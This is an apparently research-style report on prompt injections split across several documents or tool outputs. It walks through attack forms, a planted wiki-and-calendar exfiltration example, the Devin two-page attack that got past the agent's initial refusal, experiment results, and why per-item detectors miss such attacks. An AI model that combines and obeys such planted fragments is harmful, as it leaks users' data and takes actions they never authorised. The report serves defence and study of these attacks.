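# Detecting prompt injections spread across several documents or tool outputs

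## What a prompt injection spread over several sources is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on large language models (LLMs) in which the attacker gives the model text that changes what it does. In an indirect prompt injection, that text is in outside content, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, that the system reads while working for someone else. In a fragmented injection, which some papers call multi-payload, the attacker divides the malicious objective among several such texts, so that no single one states it and the system puts the pieces together.

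In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, placed prompt injection first among the risks to LLM applications for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Known incidents remain few, so the ranking reflects practitioners' judgement more than a count of harm. Publicly known incidents seem even rarer for injections spread over several sources, and most of what researchers know about these attacks comes from their own experiments.

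### How outside text reaches the model

An LLM on its own knows only what its training data held. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes up for this by looking things up when a question arrives. Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, break the process into three steps. An embedding model turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that stands roughly for its meaning. The system compares that vector with the vectors of all the documents in its collection, usually by cosine similarity,

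sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which comes close to 1 when two texts are about the same thing, and keeps the K documents that score highest (five, in their experiments). It then puts the question and those documents into the model's context, the stretch of text the model works from, and the model answers. The insertion is automatic, as *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, and the model may read the documents as trusted context.

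Ranking is not a reliable defence against malicious text. Chang, Bao and colleagues found that malicious text written without regard to ranking never reached the top results for natural questions in any of 11 standard document collections, but they then built a method that gets such text retrieved nearly every time. Ranking still constrains fragmented attacks. If the system reads only the top K documents, the attacker must get every necessary fragment into those K documents for the same question.

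An agent is an LLM with tools: it can search a mailbox, open a web page, edit a file or send a message. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes the standard loop, in which the agent receives the user's prompt and then cycles through reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs until it requests no more tools. The program around the model, known as the harness, assembles the context and dispatches the calls. Each tool output is added to the context, and the model picks its next action based on the full context. A simple RAG system takes in outside text once per question, while an agent takes it in at every turn of the loop, and what it reads at one turn can determine what it fetches at the next.

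*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists six places where an attacker might put text: skills (packaged instructions for a type of task), tool descriptions, the observations that tools return, memory, existing external files, and files the attacker creates. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) separates short-term memory, which ends with the session, from long-term memory, which the agent stores and retrieves in later sessions without verifying where an entry came from. For all six, the useful unit is the item, meaning one retrieved document, passage, message or tool output.

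### Indirect prompt injection

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea that when an application retrieves outside content, an attacker can inject prompts without access to the application, by writing them where it will read them. Until then, most work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user. The attacker can plant the text on a page that a search will turn up, or email it to the victim. The paper demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat service, among other systems, and attributed the weakness to the way such applications blur the line between data and instructions.

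The diagnosis still holds for web agents. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) describes how their running history mixes the user's instruction with page content, with no reliable mechanism for treating the first as an instruction and the second as data. The potential harm has grown, however. Planted text can distort the answer in a system that only answers questions, but in an agent it can also trigger actions and expose sensitive information, as *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) notes.

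*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls only some of the content the agent retrieves, and cannot change the user's task, the operator's standing instructions, the model's weights or the tools. Any damage therefore has to come from the agent using permissions it already has. Liu and colleagues allow the attacker to prepare by guessing the user's task and likely workflow and rehearsing against a comparable agent, but the attacker cannot change the planted text once the real run begins.

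Wording alone does not show whether a sentence is an injection. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." That sentence is material to report on if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A fragment is harder to judge because part of the instruction is in another source.

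### Dividing the objective

Suppose an attacker plants text in a company's wiki and calendar. According to the wiki page, a supplier summary is final only with the price annex attached. According to the calendar note, final summaries go to an archive address, which belongs to the attacker. An employee then asks an office agent for the weekly supplier summary. The agent reads both texts, writes the summary, attaches the annex to make it final, and mails both to the archive address, which gives the attacker the company's prices.

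Either text could be genuine, since companies have rules about what a complete report contains and keep archive mailboxes. Neither is addressed to an AI system, contains a request to disregard anything, or mentions disclosure. The table shows what an agent does if it trusts everything it reads.

| Planted texts the agent reads | What the agent does | What reaches the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Gives the summary to the employee | Nothing |
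| Wiki page only | Gives the employee the summary with the annex | Nothing |
| Calendar note only | Sends the summary to the archive address | The summary, without the annex |
| Both | Sends the summary and the annex to the archive address | The summary and the prices |

Even by itself, the calendar note calls for sending something outside the company, and anyone who knew the real archive address would reject it. But the note doesn't mention prices and the wiki page doesn't give a destination, so the objective of getting the annex to the attacker appears only when the two are combined.

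Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, name two properties of these attacks. Local incompleteness means that no single fragment fᵢ states the whole malicious objective h. Global sufficiency means that the fragments together imply it, so some way of combining them, C, gives C(f₁, …, fₙ) ≈ h. They studied a slightly different situation, in which a harmful request is scattered through a long context and followed by a neutral question, with no innocent user involved. Lee and colleagues applied the idea to tool-using agents, where h is an action that the user never authorised. They also placed the fragments in separate tool outputs, and the attack still succeeded at least some of the time on most of the models they tried.

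Local incompleteness limits what a fragment states, but Fu and colleagues accept that an individual fragment may still contain information relevant to safety. Only some fragments will look suspicious to a careful reader. Once an agent is involved, global sufficiency depends on more than the fragments. The wiki page and the calendar note cause a leak only because the employee asked for a supplier summary and the agent could read the annex and send mail. Judging whether a set of texts is dangerous therefore requires knowing the task and the tools as well as the texts.

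### The forms it takes

The simplest form splits the injection into complementary pieces. Fu and colleagues sort these by the reasoning needed to join them. In aggregation, one fragment might give an action and another its target. In a chain, each fragment is needed to interpret the next. In their multi-hop form, the model first has to infer a linking idea that no fragment names. The supplier example is closest to a chain, since the model needs the wiki page to interpret the word "final" in the calendar note. An attacker who wants a wrong answer rather than an unauthorised action can split a false statement in the same way. *InceptionRAG* (2026) spreads the claim that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup over two documents, so that the claim follows from the two together but appears in neither.

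An attacker can also use one page to send the agent to another. Greshake and colleagues anticipated this in 2023 with a small injection that makes the model fetch a larger one from elsewhere. Such an injection is fragmented if each page holds only part of the objective. If the first page only points to the second, which holds the entire instruction, local incompleteness fails and the injection is an ordinary one that the agent reaches through another page.

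In other attacks, the pieces take effect in stages, each changing the situation that the next relies on. Liu and colleagues describe StepJack, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, as breaking an adversarial goal into innocuous-looking sub-steps along a path of pages. The model has to connect fewer of the pieces itself when the effects of earlier stages persist. For example, a file saved early in a task is still there later, even if the agent can no longer see the text that prompted it to save the file.

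An attack can also accumulate weak hints. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that plants five documents for one question, all in a neutral reference style and all supporting the same false claim, each with a different rhetorical role. The attacker also sets how much of each paragraph stays benign. This is a kind of coordinated poisoning, in which an attacker plants several documents supporting one false claim so that a system retrieving them gives a wrong answer. It is a borderline case under the definition, because each document already leans towards the claim and the attacker has spread out persuasive weight more than content. If retrieval misses one of the five, the claim loses some support, whereas an attack like the World Cup example fails if either of its documents is missing.

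Finally, the pieces may arrive in different sessions. An agent's context typically resets between sessions, so the early pieces must be stored elsewhere until the later ones arrive, most obviously in long-term memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) models an attack in which planted text reaches the agent in a tool result during one session, the agent's memory system records it, and a later session retrieves it. The attacker never needs to alter the memory system. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the gap between planting and retrieval can be days or weeks, so a check confined to a single turn cannot cover both.

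Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, argues that memory is only one such holding place. Others include a database row, a file in a shared folder, a scheduler queue or a setting that the next agent reads, and often none of these records which prompt a value came from. One of Azarafrooz's examples is an injection split into innocuous fragments and delivered one at a time over more than 50 sessions. In the supplier example, the agent might save the rule about the annex as a standing preference in March and read the calendar note in June. A complete malicious rule that sits in memory until something triggers it is not a fragmented attack, despite the delay, because it is still a single text.

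### Attacks that resemble it

A prompt injection is fragmented if its plan needs several texts, regardless of how many steps the agent takes. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues imagine a web page that tells a coding agent to start a web server on its own files, open that server to the internet and send the address to the attacker. The agent takes several steps, but the injection is not fragmented because anyone who reads the page can see the whole plan.

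Encoding an instruction is different from splitting it across sources. An attacker may write an instruction in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, so that a human reviewer or a simple filter cannot read it. The instruction is still complete, and decoding that one item recovers it. A fragment contains only part of an instruction, even if it is in plain English. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues therefore record the two properties separately. One case they document is a PDF that led Anthropic's Claude, operating a computer, to decode and run a hidden command. They class it as a single payload that needs transformation. An attacker can also combine the two techniques by encoding each fragment.

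In the remaining similar attack, the user is malicious. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) lists "payload splitting" among direct injections, in which a user spreads instructions over several prompts that are not clearly malicious until combined. In the related Mosaic Prompts, the user collects harmless-looking answers and combines them outside the system. Azarafrooz cites an espionage campaign that used this method, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025. The attackers set the tasks for an agent, which carried out roughly 80 to 90 percent of a multi-stage intrusion while treating each step as authorised security testing.

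In a fragmented injection, the user is the victim and the request is honest, so the defender can trust the request to show what the agent should be doing and compare the agent's next action against it. When the user is malicious, the defender has no such reference.

### The Devin demonstration

The best-documented case on a real product involves Devin, an autonomous coding agent made by Cognition. Security researcher Johann Rehberger described it in *AI Kill Chain in Action*, a post on Embrace The Red (dated 8 August 2025 in Simon Willison's *The Summer of Johann*). Devin had a tool that could open any port on its machine to the public internet, so that other computers could reach the program using that port. The tool was meant to let users try out websites Devin had built for them, and Devin could call it without asking a human.

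Rehberger wanted to show that a web page could turn Devin against its user. Devin at first refused the malicious requests, so Rehberger divided them between two pages that it would visit while doing research or looking into a software issue. Instructions on the first page had Devin start a web server that exposed the machine's files, then visit the second page. Instructions there had it open the server's port to the internet and send the public address to the attacker. Devin did all of this without objection, and the files became readable from outside.

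The attack needed both pages. A file server that nobody outside can reach leaks nothing, and an open port with no server behind it gives an intruder nothing to read. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues therefore classify the attack as multi-payload, the only one among the six publicly documented cases they examine. They chose the six for variety, so the proportion doesn't show how common such attacks are. This attack is less subtle than the supplier example, because a web page that asks an agent to serve its own files should raise suspicion by itself.

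It is unclear how much splitting the attack across two pages contributed to its success. The agent first refused and then complied, which fits the idea that splitting the actions hid their purpose, and Rehberger reports having learned from other agents that spreading actions across several sites or stages often works. But the post gives no count of attempts and no controlled comparison with the same requests on one page. It shows that a two-page attack could work on a commercial agent in 2025, but not how often it would. Rehberger reported the problem to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company acknowledged the report a few days later but did not answer questions about a fix, and Rehberger published after more than 120 days. His main recommendation was to require approval outside the chat for sensitive operations such as opening a port.

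### Where definitions part ways

Researchers draw the boundary in different places. The taxonomy of Chang, Nikolić and colleagues describes injections along nine dimensions, one of which is fragmentation. An attack is single-payload if one payload specifies all of it, and multi-payload if it requires complementary instructions or data from several payloads, whether the agent encounters them together or across successive interactions. Only the attacker's inputs count as payloads. If the wiki rule about the price annex had been the company's own and the attacker had added only the calendar note, the attack would presumably be single-payload, although the leak would still depend on two texts.

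Liu and colleagues study staged injection, which is different from an injection spread over several sources. They require at least two causally connected stages in the agent's recorded behaviour, each of which materially advances the attacker's goal, and they state that "fragmenting one instruction" does not qualify. In one of their attacks, an agent was processing refunds when the response to one of them arrived with an added note claiming that an earlier refund had bounced. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, accepted the claim, and three material steps later issued an unwarranted refund of $3,612.59. The attack is staged, even though its account of the supposed failure arrived in one planted note. The supplier example arguably has two stages if the agent first builds a file containing the annex and then emails it, but only one if the agent composes a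 single email with everything attached.

Two other papers use similar terms differently. *AGATE* (2026) defines a compositional attack as one that distributes a harmful effect across operations, such as reading a file and then forwarding a message, but doesn't specify how many texts prompted those operations. Chang, Bao and colleagues use "fragment" for each of two parts of a single planted text, one that gets the text retrieved and one that carries the complete malicious instruction, so a detector can see the whole instruction by reading that text alone. Results on these attacks may still be informative about fragmented injections, but a detection rate for one cannot be applied to the other without checking how the researchers built the attacks.

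## How a model joins the fragments and acts on them

A fragmented injection works only if the agent goes through four steps. It finds the fragments among everything else it has read and combines them into an objective. It then either fails to recognise that the objective is harmful or unauthorised, or recognises this and carries on. Finally, it acts on the objective. In the supplier example, the office agent connects a wiki rule about annexes with a calendar note about an archive address, overlooks that nobody asked it to send prices outside the company, and sends the email. The step that stops an attack matters, because an agent that is safe only through its inability to combine the fragments will probably become less safe as models get better at reading.

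Two 2026 papers suggest that a model can notice a problem and go ahead anyway, though neither tested fragments. *SafeDepth* trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a language model's internal activations at each layer. At layer 16 the probe separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well, scoring 0.946 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts produced a danger signal at layer 20 and still led to a harmful answer. *Safety for Whom?* reports a similar gap in assistants that perceive the world from the user's viewpoint. Gemini-3-flash-preview understood 70.7% of the requests but answered half.

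### Three ways of combining

Fu and colleagues used three types of composition in their experiment: aggregation with two fragments, chain with three, and multi-hop with four. The table gives harmless versions, in which an office assistant reads scattered notes and works out that it should order an almond cake.

| Structure | Notes the assistant reads | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | "Place the bakery order by Wednesday." "The team wants an almond cake." | Put an action together with its object |
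| Chain | "Saturday's party is for Priya." "Priya wants the cake from the spring picnic." "The picnic cake was an almond cake from Mill Street." | Use each note to interpret the next |
| Multi-hop | "Priya eats no meat or fish." "She also avoids eggs, milk and honey." "Mill Street makes a butter cake, and an almond cake with only plant ingredients." "Order Priya's cake by Wednesday." | Supply an idea that connects the notes |

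In the multi-hop case, the assistant has to infer that Priya is vegan, a word that appears in none of the notes. Fu and colleagues write this as f₁ + f₂ → z, then z + f₃ + f₄ → h, where z is the missing idea and h is the objective. The structures differ in both the number of fragments and the reasoning they need, so either could explain a difference in results.

### Requests stated and requests inferred

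Fu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and prepared four versions of each. One version stated the request in a single passage, and the other three divided it according to the three structures. They tested each version without surrounding text, and also scattered through 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from books (a token is a word or part of a word). Every test ended with the same neutral question, which asked the model to describe the complete procedure. They ran the resulting 1,200 test cases on 15 models.

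An automated judge compared each answer with the original request and scored it from 1 to 5. Only a 5, meaning that the answer fully did what the request asked, counted as unsafe. The safety ratio is the share of answers that scored lower:

SR = (1/N) Σ 1[score(rᵢ) < 5].

This is a generous measure of safety. A muddled or incomplete answer counts as safe even if the model never considered refusing.

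| Average safety ratio, 15 models | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request stated in one passage | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Aggregation | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Chain | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Multi-hop | 52% | 40% | 40% |
| Average of the three divided versions | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Dividing the request caused most of the drop in the safety ratio. With no added text, the ratio was about 44 percentage points lower for divided requests than for stated ones. The gap grew to about 53 points at 16,000 tokens and stayed there at 64,000. The 95% confidence interval around each gap was roughly four points either way, so chance variation in which requests were chosen can't explain it.

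Individual models differed widely from the averages. GPT-5.2 kept safety ratios of 75% to 82% on divided requests at 64,000 tokens. Gemini-3-Flash fell to 2% on aggregation and chains, though it was also safe on only 55% of stated requests at that length. Qwen3-next-80b-thinking became safer with longer text, and its average on divided requests rose from 44% with no added text to 60% at 64,000 tokens.

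An independent judge model checked the 300 divided versions and found that no single fragment stated a whole request and that 295 of the sets preserved the original meaning. But 161 of the sets included at least one fragment with some sign of danger, so more than half the time a warning sign was present before the models combined the fragments.

Fu and colleagues repeated the test with two models on 100 requests from another collection, HarmBench, and found a smaller gap. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had a safety ratio of 91% on stated requests and 68% to 71% on divided ones.

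### Which step fails

An unsafe answer is evidence that the model completed the first two steps, since it could hardly deliver what the request asked for without finding and using the fragments. To test those steps separately, Fu and colleagues split harmless objectives in the same way and measured how often a model identified the objective. GPT-oss-20b, a smaller relative of GPT-oss-120b, scored at least 95% under every structure and at every length. With four fragments in 64,000 tokens it scored 100%, while its safety ratio on harmful objectives in that condition was 40%. Gemini-3-Flash also scored at least 95% throughout. Every accuracy in this control is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a small set of harmless cases, but the contrast is too wide for that to matter much.

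GPT-oss-120b had similar safety ratios whether the fragments were near the start, in the middle or at the end of the text, although models often struggle to retrieve information from the middle of a long text. The distance between fragments mattered more. The model's safety ratio averaged 86% when the fragments were next to each other and 68% when they were spread through the whole text. For GPT-oss-20b the figures were 74% and 72%, so moving fragments together may help some models and not others.

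The models therefore seem to find and combine the fragments well and to fail at a later step. It is less clear how deeply they combine them. The fragments could contain technical details and the closing question asked for a procedure, so a model might earn a 5 by restating those details in order without considering what the procedure was for. It would then have all the information it needs to recognise the harm, but nothing would have prompted it to look for it.

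The models' written reasoning gives some support to this interpretation. Fu and colleagues classified 900 responses from GPT-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens, with reasoning effort set to low, medium or high.

| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe | Combined the fragments but missed the harm | Complied with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
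| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, the model failed at recognizing the harm far more often than at any other step. At high effort, it missed the harm only slightly more often than it gave a warning and complied. These results come from one model's reasoning at one text length, and written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model answers as it does. Still, the pattern makes sense if combining the fragments and judging the result draw on the same limited amount of thinking.

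### What more thought and more caution cost

Extra reasoning helped most in long texts. Fu and colleagues found that raising GPT-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its safety ratio on divided requests from 72% to 92% with no added text, and from 12% to 63% at 64,000 tokens. Even at high effort, the model gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the divided requests in the longest texts.

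The researchers added a standing instruction to consider the potential harm of the combined information before answering, which raised the average safety ratio on divided requests from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b, from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1, and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. A model can't learn what is harmful from such an instruction, so these models presumably already had the knowledge and weren't applying it.

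The instruction also made two of the three models refuse more harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Refusals rose from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2, but fell slightly for GPT-4.1.

Safety training caused a much larger increase in refusals of harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The average safety ratio on divided requests rose from 34% to 82% with SafePATH and to 55% with STAR-1. But on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that tests for exaggerated caution, refusals rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePATH and to 36.4% with STAR-1. Both versions had a perfect safety ratio on stated requests, so testing only those would have missed the remaining weakness on divided requests.

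All of this concerns the refusal of harmful requests, not prompt injection. The difference matters most at the recognition step. The AdvBench requests are harmful no matter who makes them, but an injected objective may be an ordinary action, such as forwarding a report or deleting a file, that is wrong only because the user never asked for it.

The combining step also differs from an attack on an agent, because the experiment's closing question prompted the model to put the fragments together. An agent under attack is working on a task the attacker didn't set, so either that task has to bring the fragments together, as the request for a supplier summary does, or the attacker has to plant a reason to combine them.

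### From answers to actions

Lee and colleagues took the second route. They tested agents built on seven models in three settings: email, the code-hosting site GitHub and the workplace chat service Slack. Each setting had three ordinary user tasks. They paired each task with nine attack objectives, three each for leaking data, damaging someone's reputation and deleting things, which made 81 pairs for each model. An attack succeeded only if the agent's tool calls and the final state of the environment showed that it had achieved the objective.

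The planted text had two fragments, filler text around them, and a closing cue that told the agent to find the fragments, combine them and follow the result. The cue couldn't mention the action, its target, the tool or the data. The researchers' method, adaptive long-context prompt injection (AdaLCPI), repeatedly tests the fragments and the cue on the target agent and revises them, running the agent up to 129 times for each pair.

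With 8,000 tokens of filler, the attack succeeded on 61.4% of pairs, averaged over the seven models. An explicit instruction revised in the same way, without filler, succeeded on 32.8%. Unrevised fragments succeeded on 5.1%.

| Attack success rate | Explicit instruction, revised | Fragments, not revised | Fragments, revised, in one text | Fragments, revised, in separate tool outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
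| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 2.5% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 3.7% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 0.0% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 4.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3% | 3.7% | 61.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 13.6% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 7.4% | 72.8% | 33.3% |
| Average | 32.8% | 5.1% | 61.4% | 40.7% |

The last two columns use 8,000 tokens of filler in total. Splitting helped the attack most on models that resisted the revised explicit instruction, such as Qwen-3.6-27B, and barely helped on GPT-4.1. On Ministral-3-14B, a different way of searching for explicit instructions reached 84.0%, more than revised fragments in one text achieved at any filler length. So splitting seems to get around whatever makes a model resist explicit injections, and an attacker has little reason to use it on a model that already follows them.

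Users would often have had a chance to notice that something was wrong, because the agent completed an average of 49.4% of their tasks (its utility) when the attack was in one text with 8,000 tokens of filler.

### How much depends on adaptation

The rise from 5.1% to 61.4% combines two advantages. Revision makes the planted text better suited to its target, and it also gives the attacker many more tries. If each try succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries would be

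1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which exceeds 99% for p = 0.051 and n = 129. Real tries aren't independent, because some objectives are much harder than others, but repetition can matter a great deal. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, working through a graphical interface without safeguards. A single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%.

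Lee and colleagues allowed the explicit instruction as many tries as the fragments, so extra tries can't explain the difference between 32.8% and 61.4%. Chance in the search doesn't seem to explain it either. When they repeated both searches three times on four of the models, the fragments had the higher average success rate on every one.

The 61.4% figure is the share of pairs for which the search found a text that achieved the objective at least once, which is another reason not to read it as a victim's risk. An agent's behaviour varies between runs, and the published results don't show how often the same text would work again. A real attacker would also have to guess the user's task, whereas the search revised each text against the same task on which it was scored. But an attacker who can plant text in many places needs only an occasional success.

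### What the filler and the fragments contribute

Lee and colleagues tested explicit and split instructions with and without 8,000 tokens of filler, to separate the effect of splitting from that of long text. They revised the attack separately for each combination. They used only the four models on which splitting had raised attack success the most, so the success rates are higher than they would be for all seven.

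| Average success rate, four models | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Fragments and cue | 0.0% | 75.3% |

Filler by itself didn't make the agents more vulnerable, since the explicit instruction succeeded slightly less often with it. Fragments without filler failed on all 324 pairs, but with 2,000 tokens of filler, their success rates on the same four models averaged about 70%. Most of the gain therefore comes from an amount of filler about as long as a long email thread. Over all seven models, the success rate was 54.1% at 2,000 tokens, 61.4% at 8,000 and 60.8% at 16,000.

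The complete failure without filler is odd, given that the models in the refusal experiment by Fu and colleagues gave unsafe answers to almost half of the divided requests with no surrounding text. Two fragments followed immediately by an order to combine them may look like an injection, while a neutral question from the user doesn't. Or an agent may find it easier to see what the fragments mean when they are side by side, as GPT-oss-120b seemed to. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

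Lee and colleagues also tested whether the attacks depended on the fragments. They took attacks that had succeeded with 8,000 tokens of filler on those four models, replaced one or both fragments with neutral text of the same length, and ran each altered attack three times. With the cue alone, no attack succeeded. With the cue and one fragment, success ranged from 0% to 29.3%, depending on the model, the setting and which fragment remained, with the highest rate for Gemma-4-31B in the email setting. Most of the attacks thus needed both fragments, but in some cases the remaining fragment revealed too much, and the agent could fill in the missing part. A defender can similarly remove sources to find out what is driving an agent's next action.

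### Fragments in separate tool outputs

The main experiment put both fragments in the same retrieved text. This report counts that text as a single item, and a detector given the full text would have the whole attack in its input. Lee and colleagues also ran a smaller test that does fit this report's definition, with each fragment in its own tool output. The attack's average success rate was 40.7% with 8,000 tokens of filler in total and 47.6% with 16,000.

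These figures don't isolate the effect of separating the fragments, because the researchers also made other changes. They repeated each fragment three times within its output and added a short passage to the first output encouraging the agent to remember and combine related information. The changes seem to have helped on some models. With 16,000 tokens, the rate rose from 49.4% with the fragments together to 77.8% with them apart on GPT-5.1, and from 63.0% to 96.3% on Ministral-3-14B. On Qwen-3.6-27B, it fell from 72.8% to 3.7%. An agent's resistance to one arrangement of fragments evidently doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another.

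The attacks Lee and colleagues tested all contained text that openly told the agent to combine fragments, which a defender could look for. The supplier example has no such text, because the employee's request brings the two rules together. The study doesn't show how often agents fall for attacks like that. It also doesn't show why some attacks failed. An agent might have missed the fragments, treated them as material to summarise, or recognised the attempt, and all three count as failed attacks.

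### Newer models

GPT-5.6-Luna, a low-cost model that OpenAI introduced in July 2026, resisted far better than the others. With the fragments in one text, attacks on it succeeded at most 14.8% of the time, at 16,000 tokens of filler. With the fragments in separate tool outputs, no attack succeeded at either length. It also resists ordinary injections much better than GPT-5.1-thinking, scoring 0.897 against 0.423 on known injections through search and function calls in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Resistance to whole injections may therefore carry over to fragments to some extent, but it doesn't always, since Qwen-3.6-27B resisted explicit instructions fairly well but not fragments in one text.

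OpenAI also tested these models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded in 2.94% of attempts against Luna and 3.77% against Sol, the family's flagship. These rates are per attempt, so they aren't comparable with success after up to 129 runs. GPT-Red could control only one message per attack, so the test didn't cover fragments spread over several items. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but that result doesn't address fragments either.

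The closest evidence on recent Claude models comes from a study of jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested fixed disguises, including splitting a request into pieces. These succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. As in the agent experiment, attacks that adapted to the model's replies did much better. The strongest method succeeded on 8.5% of harmful requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. The later Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable than Fable 5 to the two attack methods that Franco ran against all three models, giving way on 8.19% of attempts compared with 2.72%.

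The success rate of fragmented injections against the most capable current agents is unknown. Neither of the two studies of fragments covers these models. The only Claude models that Fu and colleagues tested were Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and Lee and colleagues tested no Claude models. No independent replication of the agent experiment seems to have appeared since its publication in September 2026, although related work has split injections across entries in security logs.

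## Why checking each item separately misses the attack

A common defence is to check outside text before the agent reads it. A per-item detector scores one document, message or tool output without seeing the others, and the system then blocks that item or lets it through. In the supplier example, the detector would judge the wiki page and the calendar note separately. Better training could correct some of its mistakes, but others would remain because the evidence lies in the combination of the two texts.

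### From text to score to threshold

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, describe two kinds of detector, both built on language models. Either kind turns a document into a series of vectors, one per token. A classification detector computes two numbers from the first vector, one for "clean" and one for "injected". A generative detector uses the last vector, from which a language model normally predicts the next word, and compares the numbers for "no" and "yes". A standard formula, the softmax, turns the pair into a probability of attack,

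p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁)),

where z₁ is the number for "injected" or "yes" and z₀ is the other one.

The simplest rule flags the document if z₁ is larger, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. An operator can also set the threshold from data. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) ran three public detectors on harmless prompts and set each detector's threshold so that only 1% of those prompts exceeded it. This gave thresholds of 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. Biswas then kept them fixed while testing other kinds of text, as an operator would probably do. The 1% false-positive rate holds only if the new harmless text resembles the prompts used to set the thresholds.

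Some defences remove the suspicious part of an item and pass on the rest. Chen, Li and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. Segmentation removal splits a document into sentences, runs the detector on each, and rejoins the sentences that pass. Extraction removal uses a model trained to copy out the injected instruction, then deletes the matching text from the document. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model that takes the user's instruction and the outside data and, in one step, outputs the data without the injection. Having the user's instruction helps the model keep harmless commands, such as the entries in a to-do list.

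None of these methods solves the problem of fragmented attacks if the system applies them to one item at a time. Segmentation may even make the problem worse, because it can split a plan spread over two sentences of the same page before the detector sees it. DataFilter's design is based on the observation that all prompt injections rely on imperative sentences, but neither text in the supplier example needs one, since both only describe office procedure.

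### What a single item cannot show

A toy model shows the limit of checking each item separately. Suppose an agent reads two items, each with a label of m random bits, like a reference number. In a harmless pair, the two labels are independent, and each of the 2ᵐ possible labels is equally likely. In an attack pair, the attacker draws one label the same way and puts it on both items. The two kinds of pair are otherwise identical.

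A detector that reads one item sees a uniformly random label L whether or not there is an attack. Whatever score s it computes, and whatever threshold t the operator sets,

P(s(L) ≥ t | attack) = P(s(L) ≥ t | harmless).

When a detector checks a single item, its recall therefore always equals its false-positive rate, which is no better than flagging items at random. A larger model or more training data would not help. But a check that compares the two labels catches every attack. It raises a false alarm only when two harmless labels happen to match, which has probability 2⁻ᵐ, or about one harmless pair in a thousand with ten-bit labels.

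In the label example, a filter that reads one item at a time fails even with unlimited computing power, because it lacks the information it needs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a different kind of limit. Under a cryptographic assumption, a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects can't reject certain adversarial prompts. The theorem doesn't rule out that a slower filter could succeed.

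Combining the separate verdicts can make matters worse. A natural rule is to raise the alarm if the detector flags any item. Suppose it flags 10% of all possible labels. The two items in an attack pair share a label, so the detector flags both or neither, and the alarm goes off for 10% of attacks. A harmless pair has two independent labels and so two chances to trigger it:

1 − (1 − 0.1)² = 19%.

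The rule thus does worse than chance, since it flags harmless pairs almost twice as often as attacks. With five items instead of two, it would flag 10% of attacks and 41% of harmless sets. Requiring the detector to flag both items of a pair would still catch 10% of attacks, with false alarms on only 1% of harmless pairs. This works better because it is a crude joint check that makes some use of the relation between the items.

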